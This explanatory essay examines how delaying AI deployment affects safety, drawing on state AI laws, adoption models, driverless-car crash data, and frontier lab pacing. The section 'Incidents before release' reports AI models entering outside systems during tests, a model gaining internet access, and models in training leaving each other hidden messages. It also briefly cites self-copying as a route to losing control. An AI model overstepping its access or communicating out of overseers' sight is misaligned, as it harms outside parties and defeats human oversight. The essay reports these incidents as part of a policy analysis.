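AI use is growing so fast that a delay can disappear before anyone measures it. The share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose by 4 percentage points between October 2024 and October 2025, to 10 percent. If every firm in a state had adopted AI six months late, the state would have been only about 2 points behind. Suppose Colorado supplied 2 percent of the 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's winter survey, or about 2,300 firms. If earlier surveys were as large, the margin of error on a one-year change would be roughly 1.5 points, so a six-month delay across the state's whole economy would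 be barely detectable.

Colorado's law covers a much smaller part of the economy. If one in ten of the firms that use AI use it for decisions about jobs, loans or the other covered subjects, a six-month delay among them would leave the state about 0.2 percentage points behind in AI adoption. No survey of that size could detect the gap. Researchers would need data on the specific use, such as how many employers screen applicants with software, which general adoption surveys do not provide.

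In November 2025 the Census Bureau also replaced its survey question about using AI to produce goods and services with a broader one about using it in any business function. Reported use rose from 10 percent in late October to 19.8 percent in late April 2026, according to Yu and colleagues, and the new wording probably explains much of the increase. The change applied to every state, but it may have raised reported use more in states with many offices than in states with many factories. Someone comparing states carelessly could mistake that difference for the effect of a law.

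A better test may come on January 1, 2027, when California's regulations on automated decisions and Colorado's new law both take effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, including yearly revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size. California's rules apply when a system makes a significant decision without a qualified person reviewing it, while Colorado's can also apply when the system only assists the person who decides, if its output materially influences the result.

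Most small employers will have new duties in Colorado but none under California's regulations, so a researcher could track small employers' use of hiring software in both states. If Colorado's small employers fell behind California's, and large employers did not show the same gap, Colorado's law would be a likely cause. The test would work only if, before January, someone had started counting the small employers that use such software.

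## Economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

When a rule delays an AI product, the benefit of the delay depends on what people learn or repair in the meantime, so even a precise measure of its length would not show whether it did any good. Since 2023, economists have built several models of how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. The models give different answers, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people discover the danger.

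### A flaw that appears in use

Suppose an AI system would be worth 10 a year if everyone who could benefit used it. It has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause a loss of 200 at full use. Any use, however small, would reveal the flaw within a year, and the owner would then withdraw the system.

Full launch, first year: 10 − (0.1 × 200) = −10

One-tenth scale, first year: 1 − (0.1 × 20) = −1

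Every later year, either way: 0.9 × 10 = 9

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere | −10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Start at one-tenth scale, then expand | −1 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Do nothing for a year, then launch everywhere | 0 | −10 | 9 | −1 |

A small launch is as likely to reveal the flaw as a full launch, with a tenth of the expected loss. Waiting a year is the worst plan because nobody learns anything in that time. It only postpones the loss of 10 and gives up a year of benefits worth 9.

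Testing the system during the idle year makes waiting more attractive. If the tests would catch a share *p* of such flaws, the three-year total from waiting is −1 + 19*p*. Waiting beats a full launch if the tests catch more than about 47 percent of flaws, but it beats a small start only if they catch more than about 95 percent.

A small start matters even more if the owner can't withdraw the system. A full launch would then lose 10 a year on average. Starting at one-tenth scale would gain 7.1 a year on average, because the owner would expand if the first year passed safely and would otherwise be stuck with only a small harmful system.

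### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) builds a model around the danger of getting stuck with a harmful technology. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which harmful uses begin to do damage in every sector that has switched. Only some of those sectors can go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

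A sector should switch when:

αN − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (δ − α)N ÷ (ρ − h)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which yearly damage, δN, exceeds the new technology's output. Future years are discounted at rate ρ, while the old technology improves at rate g and the new one at rate h.

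A sector should switch once a year's gain exceeds the chance of getting stuck that year multiplied by the loss from being stuck.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, it falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Less dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

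Their example assumes a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2 percent in the old technology. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. The starting probability of disaster is 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. Solving the condition with these numbers gives the year in which each sector should switch.

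| Yearly damage after a disaster | New technology improves 2.6 percent a year | New technology improves 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sector's output | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Three times its output | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| Five times its output | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster technological progress means the safest sectors should adopt the technology sooner, but dangerous ones should wait longer. They give two reasons for the longer wait. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so damage grows along with the benefits. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay in adoption hardly matters, while lasting damage would be a very large loss.

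The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. When the new technology improves at 3.8 percent and the discount rate is 4 percent, the model multiplies a year's excess damage by 500 to get its total cost. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the multiplier is only 83. At that rate, the most dangerous sectors would switch after about 32 years with the faster technology and about 36 with the slower one, so faster progress would no longer delay full adoption. The effect also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, which should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner, although still gradually.

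Firms in the model switch too early because they count only the damage they will bear themselves. A tax on using the new technology can slow them down, but a uniform tax can't change the order in which they switch. Suppose a disaster would cost a social media company its full output and society five times that amount, while a bank would bear all of its own damage, equal to twice its output. Under any uniform tax, the social media company still switches before the bank, although the bank should go first.

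A tax set separately for each sector can correct this. It should be higher where more of the damage falls on outsiders and where adoption is harder to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. A well-chosen sandbox always improves on having no rule. For either policy, regulators need a rough idea of which uses are dangerous, but not exact figures. Acemoglu and Lensman cite the EU AI Act's category of high-risk uses as a real example.

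### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns how dangerous the technology is at the same speed however many sectors have adopted it. They call this a simplification, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that their case for delay depends on this assumption, because slower adoption also slows learning if people discover harms only through use.

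A January 2024 draft of the paper sets out a model with two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* for each unit of use, and if it is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that the first period reveals the harm equals the share of people using AI. If adoption is reversible, a planner who starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful should adopt it everywhere at once whenever:

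μ < (1 + β)b ÷ (d + βb)

Here β is the weight the planner gives to the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the last bracket, but its algebra gives a plus.) A planner may therefore accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. With a benefit of 10, damage of 200 and equal weight on both periods, the highest acceptable chance of a flaw is 9.5 percent. The system with a 10 percent chance is just over this limit, but would pass if the planner counted one more year.

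Gans' assumption also weakens the case for starting small. A launch to one-tenth of users would reveal a flaw only one time in ten. If nothing went wrong, the chance of a flaw would fall only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, and expanding would still have an expected loss of 8.2 in the next year. A safe year would justify expansion only if the first launch had reached more than half of all users. So when adoption is reversible, the best first step in Gans' model is either full use or none.

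The answers change again when adoption can't be undone. Gans compares each case with one in which the planner can't learn anything. An optimistic planner here is one who, on current evidence, expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Irreversible, optimistic planner | Irreversible, pessimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly | May adopt faster |
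| Through tests before use | No change | Adopt more slowly | No change |

Which of the two assumptions fits better depends on the product. Gans notes that testing before sale works for drugs and building materials, where the test resembles real use, but works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once millions use it. On this reasoning, a vendor could check hiring software for bias by running it on old applications, without putting anyone's job at risk. It is much harder to find out how a companion chatbot affects lonely teenagers without teenagers using it.

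Harm can also take a long time to appear in real use. In an article for Business and Finance, Gans recalls the inventor Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Both were very useful, but governments eventually banned them because of the damage they did. Freon's effect on the ozone layer took decades to emerge, so a one-year trial in a few cities would not have detected it.

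### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives a dollar of damage the same weight as a dollar of lost output, which suits discrimination or fraud better than human extinction. *The AI Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) examines the extreme case, where AI makes people much richer but might kill everyone. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper.

In the simpler of its two models, society should keep using AI as long as:

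yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and the values that economists put on safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or about 6 years of consumption. At that ratio, if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, any extinction risk above about 1.7 percent a year would be too high. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more, so at some point they should stop taking the risk.

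How long society should run AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With the slowest decline that Jones considers, and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. With a faster decline, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction would be 4 percent.

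In Jones' second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for growth of 10 percent a year.

| How fast extra income loses value | AI brings growth only | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| Faster | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| Faster still | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

Medical progress raises the limit so much because, like avoiding extinction, it saves lives. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, each year of delay would mean extra deaths equal to about 0.5 percent of the population. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least about half a percentage point, and by more once lost income is included. Neither model includes learning or safety work, though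 Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much safety spending is justified. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Allowing for the possibility that safety spending doesn't work very well, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. His central case gives 15.8 percent, but it assumes, without measurements of either number, that society could eliminate half the risk and that one year's GDP would buy half of that reduction.

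### Speed limits, pauses and pilots

Newer models combine these ways of learning. In Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), *Technology Speed Limits*, society learns both as time passes and as a technology is used more, and a company can't reverse its steps. The company takes too many risks because it gains more than society if the technology succeeds or loses less if it fails. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns should limit how far it can expand in each period and revise the limit as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing for staying below the limit. Because it is more willing to take risks than society, it will hold back further only for reasons society would share, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to expand.

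In the example of the hidden flaw, such a limit would allow one-tenth use in the first year and full use in the second if nothing went wrong. Slower expansion can also give researchers time to reduce the danger, and adding this to the model doesn't change the recommended policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 public call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

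*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines pauses in building AI rather than delays in selling it. A pause has to start before the risk passes a fixed ceiling, last long enough for safety research to protect the work that follows, and end before the developer's lead runs out. A pause of the wrong length can fail even when everyone uses the time well. In one scenario, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of learning, but the lead allows only 12.

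Companies also have reasons to start small even where no rule requires it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, finds that more uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both piloting and waiting, while the value of installing a full system stays the same. A pilot is better than waiting if the skills the firm gains are worth more than the pilot costs. But a pilot that teaches a bank to connect AI to its accounts won't necessarily show whether the system treats borrowers fairly.

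Rules can also make a product safer without changing its launch date. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The supplier may spend too little on safety because the businesses that benefit don't pay it the full value of the improvement. A minimum safety standard raises this spending, but a strict one reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

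### Where a patchwork puts the delay

Differing state rules can produce a small-scale trial without anyone designing one. If a few states allow a new kind of hiring software while others hold it back, any hidden bias harms applicants only in the first group, and legislators in the second can learn from it. The states that wait lose only a year or so of benefits. But this works only if someone measures the results and the early states are large enough to reveal the problem. On Gans' assumption, a state with 2 percent of the population would have a 2 percent chance of exposing the flaw.

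The harm also has to stay where the system is used. Suppose the system in the example could do its full damage of 200 from any one state, perhaps because criminals there could use it to attack computers everywhere. Launching in a tenth of the country would then bring a tenth of the benefit and the whole risk. The expected result in the first year would be −19, worse than the −10 from launching everywhere, because holding back the product elsewhere would give up benefits without reducing the risk.

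Many of the most serious AI risks cross state borders. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use it in any state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies why countries might agree to stop building AI far more capable than people, lists a system's ability to copy itself among the ways humans could lose control. State borders would not contain such a system. Rules on hiring, lending and health insurance mostly deal with local harm, so we can learn more from differences between state rules in those fields.

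Companies can remove even this benefit by following the strictest state's rule everywhere. If a California requirement makes a company hold back a product nationwide, no other state gains experience with it. A year's delay then yields no new knowledge about the product unless the company or an outside group uses the time for testing.

A more basic problem with legal doubt is that it delays the wrong uses. Uncertain rules make firms postpone projects whose costs they can't recover. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the uses that should wait longest are those that would do the most damage to other people and be hardest to reverse. The two groups overlap only partly, as these rough judgments suggest.

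| Use of AI | Money lost if the firm gives it up | Possible harm to others | Likely delay from legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant paid for monthly | Little | Low | Short |
| Scheduling system built on one hospital's records | A lot | Low to moderate | Long |
| New companion chatbot from a company that already runs one | Little | High for some users | Short |
| Publishing the weights of a frontier model | Little, since training is already paid for | Possibly very high | Long only if the developer fears being sued |

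The hospital may wait two years for its legislature to settle a question about patient notices, while patients go without a useful and fairly safe tool. The chatbot company can launch immediately and withdraw cheaply if the law changes. The size of its investment does not reflect the harm its chatbot might do to a teenager.

The overlap is largest where sunk costs also make a technology hard to abandon. An insurer that has spent heavily on automated claims and dismissed its claims staff can't easily return to the old system, so making it hesitate has some value. But firms already hesitate over such projects for ordinary business reasons, so legal doubt further delays the projects that were already moving slowest. Yu and colleagues found that AI was deeply embedded in the operations of only 11 percent of America's largest listed companies in 2025, which they attribute to uncertainty about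 the risks, the high fixed cost of making models accurate enough and the difficulty of reorganising work.

The length of the delay also has little to do with safety. Colorado moved its deadlines for automated decisions because legislators couldn't agree and a company sued, not because of new evidence about hiring software. Under an adaptive speed limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, the date would depend on such evidence.

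A patchwork can still contain well-targeted rules. California's ban on toys with companion chatbots works much like the sandbox that Acemoglu and Lensman describe, since it holds back one product whose users are especially vulnerable and leaves most other uses alone. The ban is set to run until 2031, whatever researchers learn before then. Children in Texas will be able to play with the toys in the meantime, so if someone studies their experience, California could use the findings to decide whether to end its ban early or extend it.

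## What slower deployment has done for safety so far

Driverless cars offer the best chance to compare the arguments for delay with actual results, because states regulate them differently, companies launched in some cities years before others, and federal rules require the companies to report crashes.

### Where states allow driverless cars

IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) is a table of state laws from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. In July 2026 it listed 28 states that allowed some kind of deployment, though three of them allowed only a narrow use, such as Virginia's pilot scheme for driverless trucks that shield road crews. Another eight states and the District of Columbia allowed only testing, and 14 states had no specific rule. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026) counts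 26 states that allow full deployment.

New York, Massachusetts, Maryland, Vermont and Hawaii allow companies to test self-driving cars only with a licensed driver on board, so nobody can run a driverless service there. Arizona, Texas, Georgia, California and Kansas allow driverless services on different conditions. Arizona, Texas and Georgia require the same insurance as for an ordinary car. California requires a permit and at least $5 million of insurance. Kansas normally requires a licensed driver on board for the first 12 months.

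These differences have not kept out Waymo, a driverless taxi company that began as a Google project. By its own count, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five areas in Arizona, California, Texas and Georgia. It could legally open in many more places, but it expands a few cities at a time because it has to map the streets and build depots first.

California has stricter rules for driverless cars than Arizona or Texas, but it accounts for 55 percent of the miles that Waymo counts. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that riders there took about 1.53 million driverless trips in September 2026, the company's busiest month in the state. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, two years before it began limited service in Austin under Texas's lighter rules.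 Waymo is only one company, it has its roots in California, and the state is a very large market. Still, its history suggests that a strict rule with a clear route to approval holds back a service much less than a rule that requires a driver in the car.

### How often the cars crash

Crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies have had to report scrapes that a person would never report to the police. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 percent that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles with no human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers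 in the same places.

Waymo also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Its rate for all crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The results depend on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report, and they cover only one company. Cruise, Zoox and other operators had 70 crashes of similar severity, but they did not publish how far their cars had driven, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

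Waymo's own figures are more recent. The company compares its injury crashes with the rate for human drivers, which it adjusts for the streets its cars use and raises to account for unreported injuries.

| Area | Insurance the state requires | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Same as ordinary cars | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
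| San Francisco | At least $5 million | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | At least $5 million | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | Same as ordinary cars | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | Same as ordinary cars | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All five | | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. It had about three of these more serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, allowing only for chance. Waymo also chose the benchmark, which leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The independent study found a similar reduction in injuries, so Waymo's choice of method probably doesn't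 explain most of the result.

Nothing in the table suggests that California's stricter rules made the cars safer. Waymo's injury rate is lower in Phoenix and Austin than in either California area. The comparison is weak, because the same company runs all five services and the streets differ greatly, as the rates for human drivers show.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many more injury crashes a city would have if it delayed deployment. Suppose a ban keeps out a service that would have driven 20 million miles a year, about as far as Waymo has driven in Austin so far. At Waymo's average rates, a year's delay would mean about 62 more injury crashes if every driverless mile replaced one driven by a person. But Hubbard reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the service would prevent about 38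 injury crashes and cause about 13, so the delay would mean about 24 more. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so the actual figure is probably between the two estimates.

### An early forecast of the cost of waiting

In 2017 nobody had such data, so Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, built a model of future road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios they examined.

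| | Sell when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| How much safer than the average driver at launch | 10 percent | About 90 percent |
| Years until they drive 80 percent of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first scenario, the cars improve as they drive and become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. So from 2040 onwards the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, and the gap of 520,000 lives comes from the twenty-year head start. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles when the work came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

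Events have followed neither scenario. By 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the technology improved faster than in the early-launch scenario, but the number of cars grew much more slowly. Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same years, or about 4,400 miles for every Waymo mile.

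This weakens one step in the argument for early launch. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars learn from miles on the road, so delaying their launch also delays improvements in their safety. Waymo's record suggests that a company can do much of that learning with a small fleet in a few cities, as in the staged launch in the example of the hidden flaw, without selling millions of barely safer cars. But the argument about lost lives gets stronger once the cars are good. Delay did little harm in 2020, when Waymo was gathering evidence with a few cars, and it does more harm each year that a much safer service could be expanding.

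Kalra and Groves also warned that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry, and Kalra thought the best launch date was somewhere between the two extremes.

### When California stopped one company

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise driverless car was involved in a collision in San Francisco that seriously injured a pedestrian. According to KQED (2023), the company did not disclose the full details. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV set no end date and said it would restore the permits only after the company met its requirements.

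Cruise's suspension delayed deployment because of evidence about one product, and it left Waymo's cars on the road. A ban on all driverless cars would have stopped Waymo too. According to Waymo's figures, its cars in the San Francisco area have had about 500 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The Cruise case is therefore much stronger evidence for permits that a regulator can withdraw than for general delay.

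The Cruise suspension also complicates the usual complaint about overlapping authorities. The DMV shared power over driverless cars with the California Public Utilities Commission, which had allowed an unlimited expansion in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), and it repeated its objection to the expansion on the day of the suspension. This overlap meant that one agency could stop an unsafe service the other had allowed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured the costs of divided federal oversight but not this benefit. The same overlap could also let either agency hold up a safe service.

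### A cancer test that finds more tumours

Slower deployment postpones some medical benefits. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of the women's breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without AI. AI did not increase the number of false alarms.

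For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, that means screening found the cancer in 67 more. The health gain may be smaller than this suggests, because some of the extra tumours may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught in time. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. The trial doesn't show how many deaths a year's delay would cause, but it does show that a health service that waits gives up a higher detection rate, measured under careful conditions.

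The Swedish radiologists also show how a health service can learn about a medical AI system while using it. Random assignment gave them a fair comparison group, which neither Waymo nor chatbot makers have. A hospital that postpones buying such a system because its legislature hasn't settled a rule on patient notices produces no such evidence.

### Incidents before release

Robotaxis and screening software can harm people only once somebody uses them, but frontier models have already caused trouble earlier than that. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described security tests in which its Claude models entered real outside systems because a wrong setting had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic later reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use. OpenAI's models broke into another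 company's systems during an internal security test. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models in training had been able to leave each other messages for months.

No employer or customer took part in these tests, so they would have gone ahead even if state laws on hiring software or companion chatbots had delayed every purchase of AI in the country by a year. Laws on frontier developers are more relevant, but even under California's SB 53 a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to run a test.

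The companies' disclosures don't reliably show how much of the total harm happens in the laboratory and how much happens outside it. A developer can watch its own tests closely but sees much less of what happens to a teenager who talks to a chatbot on a customer's app, so its reports are more likely to include incidents from tests. The disclosures do establish that some of the most worrying behaviour happens during testing, a stage that slower deployment doesn't affect.

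Pausing training does affect safety. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The eleven-day pause came with repairs to a specific fault. Colorado's employers waited two years for a law on automated decisions, but the delay itself did not fix anything in their software.

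### How much time a delay buys

While a hospital or bank waits to adopt AI, developers go on improving it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It grows like this during a delay:

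Six months: 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2 times

One year: 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times

The length of the tasks a model can complete is not a direct measure of danger. The fastest gains are in work that a computer can check, such as code. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But breaking into a computer system also has a checkable result, so the risk of cyberattacks may grow roughly as fast as the gains in checkable work.

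Rapid AI progress can reduce the safety a buyer gains by waiting. Suppose a hospital postpones an AI system for six months while other hospitals discover its faults. It can then install the version the others tested or a newer one that handles much longer tasks, but only the older version has been in use for those six months. If the hospital picks the newer version, or if the supplier has withdrawn the older one, much of the benefit of waiting disappears.

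Anthropic tried a different kind of delay in November 2026, when it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later as a result, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the delay. Research continues during the six weeks, so the company can keep improving its methods and existing models.

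Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on better models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled both waiting periods, generously assuming that they would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
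|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and they depend on Lifland's view that AI research will soon speed itself up. The comparison between the measures is more useful than the dates. A two-week limit on internal use delays the milestones more than a six-week postponement of training, because the limit applies to every new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still calls 14 days inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models remain before the critical point, so the waits would add up to at most 84 days.

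Rules on deployers don't limit developers' internal use of AI, which seems to matter a great deal. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on research is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is roughly right, a developer can keep accelerating even when its customers hesitate.

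Slower adoption could still slow development, because developers that sell fewer subscriptions have less money for chips. State rules are unlikely to reduce sales much, since they don't restrict most office uses of AI.

Governments can also delay a release directly. The United States government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 13 percent in twenty days. Taking a model off the market doesn't by itself prevent its maker from using it to build the next one.

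### What people could do with the time

Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement arguing that society may want a way to slow down while it deals with new risks, improves security and builds oversight. They asked for an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research done by AI. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

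Cybersecurity is the clearest case. An AI model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. If the maker gives the model to software companies three months before everyone else, they can find and repair many of the weaknesses before criminals get it. Even after someone finds a fault, repairs take time because every hospital and power company has to install them.

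Regulators and other institutions also benefit from more time. Officials in New York can now study hundreds of millions of driverless miles in other states, while officials in Arizona had very little evidence in 2020. A school needs a term or more to change how it sets coursework once students can have a chatbot write it. A state agency may need a year to hire people who can read a developer's safety report. On this view, the harm from a new technology depends partly on how prepared people are when it arrives, so a delay helps even if the product doesn't change.

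The argument for delay is strongest when the delay limits what attackers can get, but state rules on deployers mostly delay adoption by legitimate organizations. A hospital that puts off AI tools because it is unsure what the law requires may also put off tools that would protect its network, while criminals ignore disclosure rules. The early-access scheme is useful because defenders get access first, whereas a general slowdown in adoption delays them too.

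The length of the delay is also a problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and probably an agreement with China, because the United States' lead is much shorter than that. A state legislature that meets once a year can't delay a technology built elsewhere for years. It can give its own agencies, schools and employers some months to prepare for particular uses, such as hiring software or companion chatbots, which is useful if they do prepare.

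### Who waits and who doesn't

Delay can also leave riskier uses of AI in place. When a rule leads a company to postpone an official system, its staff may go on using tools they chose themselves, as the Census answers on employees' use suggest. An employee who pastes customers' records into a personal chatbot account creates a privacy risk that an approved system, with a contract and access controls, would have reduced.

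Legal doubt may also hold back careful companies more than careless ones. For example, a New York City employer that waited for an independent audit before using hiring software fell behind the many competitors that ignored the city's law. This kind of delay can lead to more harm than no delay at all. Suppose two companion chatbots each have 100,000 users in a state, and the careful company's chatbot harms 1 user in 1,000 while the careless company's harms 5 in 1,000. If the careful company withdraws because it can't tell what the law requires, it avoids harming 100 users. But if more than a fifth of its users switch to the careless company's chatbot, more people are harmed in total.

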